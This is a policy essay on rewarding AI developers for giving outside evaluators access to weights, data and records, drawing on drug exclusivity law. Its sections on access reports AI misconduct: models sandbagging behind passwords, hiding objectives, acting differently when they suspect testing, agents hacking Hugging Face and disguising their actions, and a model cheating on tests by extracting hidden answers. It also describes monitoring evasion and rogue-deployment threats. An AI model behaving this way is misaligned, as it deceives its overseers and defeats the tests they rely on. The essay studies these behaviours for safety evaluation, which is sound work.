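# Designing incentives for AI developers to disclose model internals to evaluators: lessons from drug exclusivity

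## The problem and the drug-law comparison

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before release, and many now let outsiders test them too. Outsiders can judge a model with more confidence if they can examine the trained model itself, its training data and the developer's own test results, as well as the model's answers. Developers mostly keep the trained model, data and test results to themselves. Drug companies also guard their secrets, but they give regulators large files of data about each new medicine, and at several points the law gives them temporary protection from competitors. A similar reward might persuade AI developers to open their models to evaluators. Whether it would depends on what developers would have to give up, and the comparison also requires knowing what drug companies receive and what they give in return.

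### What a developer has to show

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. To train the model, the developer runs an enormous amount of text, images and other data through a network of simple calculations and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. During training, the developer periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. When the finished model handles a request, it also produces intermediate values, called activations, which researchers can study for clues to how it reached an answer.

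Developers also keep the results of their internal evaluations, some of them run on versions of the model without its safety measures, and deployment records such as incident reports and logs of changes made after release. "Model internals" here means all of this material, from weights to incident reports. Some developers publish their weights, but that alone doesn't reveal the training data or the internal tests.

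The most capable AI models, called frontier models, cause the most concern. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best available. An evaluator is any person or body outside the developer that tests a frontier model or checks the developer's safety claims. Some evaluators are public bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have both tested models before release. Others are private, such as the non-profit METR, which reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI have also assessed each other's systems.

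Most evaluators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, which is called black-box access. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no better access than an ordinary user. Anything beyond black-box access is inside access. Its fullest form is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer for weeks or months under agreed rules. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators who see only outputs can miss a dangerous ability.

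Developers can disclose model internals to evaluators without publishing them. Confidential disclosure means showing information to an evaluator or regulator who must keep it secret, while public disclosure lets anyone read it, including competitors. Financial auditing combines the two: the auditor reads confidential records and publishes an opinion on them. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI, where the company's board and in some cases regulators get the full report and everyone else gets a summary. They also give a safety reason for withholding some information. Attackers could use details of how a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so developers already withhold them. The drawback of confidential disclosure is that the public has to trust the evaluator. A proposal to reward "transparency" is therefore hard to assess until its author says which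 kind of disclosure it would reward.

### Why developers hold back

The most serious worry is theft. A competitor or foreign government that copied the weights would have the model without paying to train it, and each additional person or machine with access adds a way for the weights to leak. An evaluator who can retrain a model, or examine the filters that block harmful requests, also learns which attacks get through. Charnock and colleagues note that this knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked, and that a dishonest evaluator could misuse it directly.

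Rivals might also learn a developer's methods without theft. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and architecture, and evaluators often ask for those probabilities. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Disclosing training data can create legal risks for developers. Copyright holders have sued developers for copying their works to train models, and plaintiffs would want an outside evaluator's account of what a dataset contains. Giving an evaluator access can also be a legal risk in itself, because privacy law limits who may see some datasets and export controls may bar foreign nationals from some technical information.

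Giving evaluators access to model internals risks bad publicity, since an evaluator may find something alarming and say so. The developer's staff also have to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often in the weeks before a release when they are busiest, and a long evaluation may delay the release.

Charnock and colleagues are fairly optimistic that good arrangements can address these objections. They judge that measures such as non-disclosure agreements, interfaces that permit deep analysis of a model without handing over its weights, on-site reading rooms and a dedicated liaison officer can probably contain the security and staffing problems. Their case rests largely on the experience of other industries, where few audited objects are as valuable, or as easy to copy, as a frontier model's weights. Better security would also do little about the publicity problem. A developer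 that fears what an evaluator will find has a reason to refuse access even if nothing ever leaks, and a reward or an obligation might get it to grant access anyway.

### How a drug reaches the market

Writers on AI usually have the American drug system in mind. A company that finds a promising compound files for a patent early, often before any patient has taken the drug, because a rival might file first. It tests the compound in the laboratory and in animals, then in people, starting with small groups of volunteers and expanding to hundreds or thousands of patients. The company and the regulator agree beforehand on the end points, the measurements that will count as success.

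The company then sends the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with details of how it makes the drug. Agency staff examine safety and efficacy together, because a drug with serious side effects may still be worth using against a serious disease. If the FDA approves the drug, the company may market it for the approved uses, but by then the patent has been running for years.

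Finally, other companies bring out generics, which are copies of an approved drug. Instead of repeating the full trials, a generic's maker shows that its copy is equivalent to the original and relies on the FDA's earlier finding that the original is safe and works. This saves a great deal of money and spares patients unnecessary experiments, but it also lets other companies use the first company's trials to enter the market.

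Three kinds of legal protection bear on when that happens, and they work quite differently.

- A **patent** is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited term. In return the inventor must publish a description full enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The holder enforces the patent by suing.
- **Regulatory exclusivity** is a period in which the regulator may not approve certain competing products. It is separate from any patent, and the company need not sue anyone, because the regulator simply withholds the approval.
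- A **trade secret** is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It has no fixed term. Showing it to someone bound to confidentiality leaves it intact, while publishing it destroys it.

Much of what AI developers hold fits the description of a trade secret, so the difference between confidential and public disclosure matters legally as well as practically. A developer can show an evaluator its weights under a duty of confidence and still keep its trade secret.

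### Four transactions

Drug law involves at least four transactions, in which different things are exchanged. People sometimes describe them as a single bargain in which companies disclose their data and receive a monopoly.

The patent is the oldest of these incentives. The inventor publicly discloses how to make the invention and in return gets a temporary right to exclude others from it. But if a company files before its drug trials start, the application cannot include the results. The public then learns what the compound is and how to make it, and very little about whether it is safe, which is mostly what an AI evaluator wants to know about a model.

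To get a drug approved, a company gives the FDA its trial data, much of it in confidence. Approval lets the company sell the drug but does not stop competitors from selling it too. Companies need no further reward to file, because they cannot lawfully market the drug without approval. Some of the information later becomes public. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* notes that the FDA reworks some of the submitted material for outside readers.

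Data exclusivity is a benefit granted in addition to approval. For a period of years that varies with the type of product, competitors may not rely on the first company's test data to get their own products approved. This isn't a reward for disclosure, because the company had to submit the same data to get approval and reveals nothing more in exchange for the protection. The usual defence of data exclusivity is that few companies would pay for trials if a rival could use the results the next day. On that view, the law rewards companies for *producing* evidence, partly by restricting what others may do with it.

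In the remaining transaction, the regulator wants studies that the company has no commercial reason to run, so it offers extra protection from competition in return for them. The main American example is paediatric exclusivity, which gives a company six more months of protection for carrying out requested studies in children.

Only patents and the extra protection granted for additional studies are clearly trades of information for exclusivity. The extra protection is closer to what an AI evaluator needs, because the studies provide evidence about how the product behaves.

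### How AI came into it

The comparison between AI and drugs began with approval. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Andrew Tutt (2017), then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, proposed a federal agency that would keep certain complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until someone had shown that they were safe and effective for their intended use and that adequate measures would prevent their misuse. Tutt thought algorithms, like drugs, were hard for buyers to assess and could cause harm that lawsuits and damaged reputations would correct too slowly. He wanted the agency in place before a disaster like those that had led Congress to strengthen the FDA. In 1937 an American manufacturer sold an untested medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than a hundred people died, most of them children. The following year, Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. It tightened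 the rules on trials only after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide.

Others took up the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and that independent experts should audit them. *Certified Safe* (2024) called for serious consideration of an approval regime for frontier AI. Opponents, including Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, warned of technological stagnation.

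The most careful treatment of the analogy is *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. The institute called "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and took no position on whether a new agency was needed. It attributed the FDA's strength to its control of market entry. Companies must produce evidence before they can sell a drug, and knowledge of how drugs work has grown as a result. AI developers face no such requirement, and large technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense. The institute also found that the analogy fits general-purpose models poorly. A regulator can test a drug against its stated use, but nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a frontier model. This is a bigger problem for Tutt's scheme today than it was in 2017, when the leading examples were self-driving cars and a quiz-playing computer.

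American policy came close to the drug model in 2026 and then moved away from it. In May the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The executive order of 2 June instead created a voluntary framework for examining the cybersecurity implications of new models (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) observed that the order disclaims any vetting or licensing before release, but doubted that the process was voluntary in practice. In October Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, renewed the call for FDA-style approval (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026). In December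 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wrote in *AI Threat Prevention Act* that federal law still did not require a risk evaluation before release.

Most of this debate concerns permission to sell, but a government could separately offer some form of exclusivity to developers who voluntarily open their models to evaluators. The costs it would have to cover look different from those of drug companies, though. Hinton estimated that satisfying the FDA costs roughly a billion dollars per drug, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they stress is great uncertainty, that a basic AI audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the most demanding kinds several million dollars a year. Drug exclusivity helps a company recover the expense of producing evidence, whereas an AI developer already has much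 of the evidence and its larger burden is the exposure that comes with showing it.

A scheme for AI therefore has to specify whether it rewards developers for showing evaluators existing internals in confidence, publishing those internals, or running new tests they would not otherwise run. It also has to specify the reward, which might be some form of exclusivity or something else developers value. Several decades of experience with drug law can help in judging whether such a scheme would work.

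## What each kind of access lets an evaluator find

A government that rewarded disclosure to get better evaluations would need to know how much each kind of disclosure improves them. Charnock and colleagues classify access by what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. They divide the first of these into black-box access, grey-box access (a partial view of the model's inner workings, or the ability to retrain it on chosen examples) and white-box access (a full view, with full control over retraining).

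Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, contributed to that paper and summarised its own view in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Apollo holds that evaluators should establish both how a model behaves and why, and that establishing why requires looking inside the model.

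### Text and probabilities

An evaluator with black-box access can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder, because evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts and the model may decline to answer. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had a week to test two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block biological content. The later version outscored every human expert who had taken SecureBio's virology test. On a set of protein-design tasks, however, the model itself refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining answers.

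A "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers any request, would largely remove that obstacle. Ordinary users never get this version, but Charnock and colleagues still class it as black-box access because the evaluator sees only text. A dishonest evaluator could also use it to help carry out a cyberattack.

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers often hide the raw version from users. An evaluator who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability, declined to help or deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging). In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI wrote that this access had let outside assessors identify cases of sandbagging or scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend) that they might otherwise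 have missed.

If the evaluator can also edit the reasoning, it can find out whether a model behaves better because it suspects a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages where the model speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The new danger is that a rival who obtained enough raw reasoning text could use it for distillation, which means training its own model on that text to copy the original model's abilities cheaply.

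Access to next-word probabilities mainly makes measurement more precise. An evaluator can use them to estimate how often a model gives a dangerous answer, instead of asking the same question over and over. The probabilities can also reveal a model's size and architecture.

### Retraining the model and looking inside it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. It lets an evaluator test what the model could do if someone retrained it, and whether it has hidden abilities. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested this with a game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, which meant doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts,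 vary the prompts and run detectors on the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly labeled all three normal models as sandbaggers. It then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, and still classified only two correctly.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task brought every sandbagging model back to full performance. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so the team got a good estimate of what the models could do but could not tell which had been hiding their abilities. Taylor and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may restore the abilities of a model with a password more easily than those of a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. Fine-tuning access also carries the added risk that evaluators learn which examples remove a model's safeguards.

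Activations can carry information that never appears in a model's output. Gradients, which measure how the output would change if internal values changed slightly, help an evaluator search for whatever triggers a hidden behaviour. According to Apollo Research, researchers at Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, while the model's text expressed such awareness at only 0.8%. The researchers also suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness and saw some kinds of misbehaviour increase. An outsider with access only to text could not have done either. Charnock and colleagues consider access to activations and gradients the riskiest kind of model access, because someone with enough of both might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights.

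Deeper access to a model does not guarantee that an evaluator will find more. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% and used only text. A second model wrote many varied openings, which the target then continued. No tool that read or altered activations did as well. Several of these tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit, but one made the agent worse on easy and hard models alike, cutting its success rate to 22.3%.

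This is the clearest evidence against the idea that more access always improves evaluation, though it has limits. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence, and a human specialist might have learned more from the activations. The best-performing text tool also needed control over the prompt format, which an ordinary chat user does not have.

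### Checkpoints and training data

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that tests of the final checkpoint come too late. Developers use models internally long before release, and some of the worst harm could happen then, for instance if a model sabotaged the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not cover. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo gave the example of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The behaviour had arisen much earlier in development, so in Apollo's view tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it.

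The points about internal use and company procedures are hard to dispute. It is less certain that earlier checkpoints would expose a scheming model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a model might scheme clumsily at some stage of training and later learn to hide it. Tests of the final version would then fail only if the model had become good at choosing when to misbehave *and* its reasoning had become too obscure to interpret. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and nobody has yet found a real case on which to try the method. Apollo also plans to offer these assessments, so it would benefit from demand for them. The UK AI Security Institute has made a more modest case for testing at intervals, for example when a model in training first outperforms the previous best. Access to checkpoints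 multiplies the raw reasoning text that could leak, and some checkpoints predate the model's safety training.

Training data can show where a behaviour came from. If an early checkpoint games its tests, the cause may be one faulty dataset, which the developer can easily fix, or hundreds of training tasks that each rewarded the behaviour slightly. Only someone who sees the data can tell which. An evaluator can also use the data to see how much text the model was trained on about a subject such as pathogens, and so decide which abilities to test for.

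Apollo would also give evaluators a log of the developer's decisions during training. If staff repeatedly respond to suspicious reasoning by adding better-looking training examples until it stops, they may be teaching the model to hide it.

Anthropic ran the best-known experiment on how much such access helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model documents describing supposed flaws in the automated scoring systems that developers use in training. They then trained it to exploit those flaws without revealing that it was doing so. Four teams, who knew only that something might be wrong, had three days to find out what. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using a mixture of trick prompts, analysis of activations and searches through the data. The fourth team could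 only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

The result favours inside access, but only one team lost, and the winners had both weights and data, so the result does not show which mattered more. The data may have been unusually helpful because they included documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. Sheshadri and colleagues later found that models trained on descriptions of a behaviour are easier to audit than models trained on examples of it.

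Apollo distinguishes two kinds of secret that training data and methods can expose. Some are valuable only in bulk, like the dataset itself. Others fit into a few sentences, like the details of an algorithm or the source of a dataset. Limiting how much data leaves the developer's servers helps protect the first kind but not the second, because an evaluator can simply remember it.

### Internal records and staff

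Internal test results and incident records let an evaluator check the developer's claims as well as the model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR had non-public material from Anthropic and judged that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), along with information about how they used and monitored AI. METR judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. That judgement depended on the companies' monitoring, which METR could have learned little about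 from the models' answers. Sharing such records can also be dangerous, because transcripts of internal tests may contain hazardous biological information and details of a company's monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it.

Evaluators can sometimes review records instead of getting deeper access to the model. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be harmful to see how dangerous they could become. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this. OpenAI instead had assessors examine its methods and results over several weeks, and it changed the procedure in response to their comments.

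Staff can explain what the records mean and what is missing from them. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, went to OpenAI's offices expecting to stay two days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts that OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clarify how it had assembled the data and once to provide a fuller set after they pointed out gaps. They ultimately received about 1,300 transcripts, including raw reasoning. In roughly 7% of these, the agents that carried out the attack had disguised some of their actions. A small part of the relevant activity was still missing, and because there was so much text, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

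A longer trial of this kind of access is under way. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in November, announced that six of its people would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo had argued in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that a developer needs confident answers to all four questions before it can safely continue. Embedded evaluators will inevitably pick up know-how, including secrets short enough to state in a few sentences.

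### When more access does not help

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a reason not to expect too much from access alone. METR (2026) had the final model and a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, the company's answers to a detailed questionnaire and information about internal incidents. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated on METR's tests more than any public model METR had tried in the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

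| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The middle one had a 95% confidence interval running from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not have the weights or activations, so we can learn little from this case about the deepest kinds of access. But the problem was with the tests, and having the weights would not have fixed them. Measuring such abilities has since become harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR survey of public models.

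The same evaluation also supports the case for deeper access, though better access would not have settled the time horizon. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misconduct. But if a later model misbehaved less, METR would worry that it had merely learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR thought evaluators could rule this out only with deep access to the company's internal systems.

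The value of access also depends on how much time evaluators have. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR (2026) had ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5. It used five tasks to study the model's effect on AI research and did not try to assess the model's alignment. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read it. If rewards grew with the amount of material disclosed, developers could therefore earn them for disclosing a lot of material that nobody uses.

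### Giving access without giving a copy

Almost none of this requires a developer to hand over its weights. The most common alternative is a controlled interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends requests, which may include fine-tuning the model or returning certain activations. The developer can log each request, limit how much data leaves and close the evaluator's account on an agreed date. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine the threats to such remote evaluations and possible safeguards.

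The evaluator can also send its tests to the developer, which runs them and returns the results. Apollo suggests this as a first step for checkpoints. For training data, it suggests a similar arrangement in which the developer would run the evaluator's search instructions and report only scores. This reveals very little to the evaluator, but the evaluator cannot follow up a surprising result and has to trust the developer to run the tests properly. It may also have to reveal its questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need privacy too, because a test loses its value if the developer can prepare the model for it.

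A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Evaluators could run their test questions on a developer's model there without either party seeing the other's material. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, would let a developer prove a statement about its training data without showing the data. Charnock and colleagues judge that such tools still need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before anyone can rely on them at the scale of a frontier model.

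Evaluators can examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, using its machines. Apollo proposes starting with an old training run, whose secrets have lost some of their value, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. These precautions work well for weights and datasets, which a thief has to copy in bulk, but much less well for ideas that an evaluator can remember. To protect those ideas, the developer depends on confidentiality agreements, as companies do when they show their accounts to financial auditors or send chip designs to a factory that also serves their rivals.

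## The terms on which developers admit evaluators today

Some developers have begun to let evaluators work inside their companies without any offer of exclusivity in return. A new incentive would have to secure better terms for evaluators than these developers already grant.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports his promise in the context of the alarm over the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's plan for a similar programme.

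Nobody had settled what employee-like access would mean. The fullest description was in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. Embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff. They could also report incidents. But Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored the findings when making decisions.

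OpenAI soon published its own expectations. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles, one of which gives it time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay makes sense for flaws that attackers could exploit. It makes less sense for findings about how a company manages risk, because then it mostly protects the company's reputation.

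### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord's four commitments included working with independent external auditors or evaluators, but it set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates were set in early December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force.

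| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls; try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is complying |

The pledges remain voluntary, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A developer could apparently meet the December deadline by contracting for a narrow review, since the commitment is to hire an auditor and the published list does not specify what the auditor must see. The accord may still matter for companies that have done less than Anthropic and OpenAI, because it gives journalists and Congress a date on which to ask who the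 auditor is.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Apollo and Transluce have published their own accounts.

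| Evaluator | What it examines | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | At first, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records |
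| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many past transcripts, and documents arguing that the models are safe |
| Goodfire | Training runs, which it monitors and helps to debug | The use of its own tools on the internals of OpenAI's models |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed.)

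These arrangements go well beyond testing the finished model shortly before release. The evaluators' freedom to choose their own questions varies. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only within a single training run. Apollo is assessing four claims about subversion that follow its own earlier proposals. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

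Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff work on OpenAI's premises for six weeks, starting in early December, using devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI approves each staff member beforehand and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

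Transluce controls the text of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will study at least one. The second restriction is hard to reconcile with one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators, which is that a model can do harm inside the company long before release. The committee will receive the complete findings. It is independent of management but belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so the public has to trust the company's own overseers to act on anything Transluce learns about unreleased models.

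Apollo's terms on publication are similar. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge for themselves. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

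Apollo Research calls these rights to describe its own working conditions "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot. They are also clearly better than what OpenAI offered a year earlier. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers had to submit any publication for written approval. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and anything testers created by using them. One excerpt also made the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester bound by those terms needed OpenAI's permission even to describe the restrictions.

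OpenAI said at the time that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it pointed to critical-risk assessments by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular that were published after such a review. It also offered to pay all its assessors and never made payment depend on the results. None of this shows that OpenAI suppressed an unwelcome finding, but outsiders could not have known if it had. The newer terms partly correct this lack of visibility.

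### The dispute over scope

Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Under its terms, Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which might well deter employees from raising safety concerns.

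Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. His role made him well informed, but he was also in a dispute with OpenAI, which had by then dismissed him and two other employees who worked on safety. Transluce, which has no such dispute, says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

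OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees whom it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This is probably true, but the objection was that OpenAI chooses which tools and models the assessors can access. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the pilots fulfill the White House accord, as OpenAI claimed, but notes that OpenAI did not mention the pledge of 12 September. The accord requires much less than Altman promised, so OpenAI can fulfill it and still break his promise.

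In December Apollo complained publicly about the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. It now risked being unable to determine whether OpenAI's models act against users or whether the safeguards would detect this, a point researchers at Nightingale also made. The article contrasts this with OpenAI's description of the pilot, which promised models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power, but it includes no direct reply from OpenAI to Meinke.

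The wording of the agreement may explain how the two sides came to differ. OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage, which allows for a narrow selection. But Apollo is supposed to assess, among other claims, the claim that training did not encourage subversion. A fault in one stage of training can undo what an earlier stage got right, so an evaluator who sees only one stage could find evidence against that claim but could hardly confirm it. If the scope stays as narrow as Meinke described, Apollo can honestly report, at most, that it found no problem in the part it saw.

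Apollo could complain publicly in this dispute because it had negotiated the right, under the new terms, to describe the limits it faced. But it could not make OpenAI widen the scope, so it had to either accept that scope or give up the best access it had ever had.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. They have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and internal tools. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), in Ukrainian, gives the fullest account of the terms. The team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment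 staff, and the company encourages employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing resident examiners at the largest banks.

Anthropic has given up any veto over the publication of METR's assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

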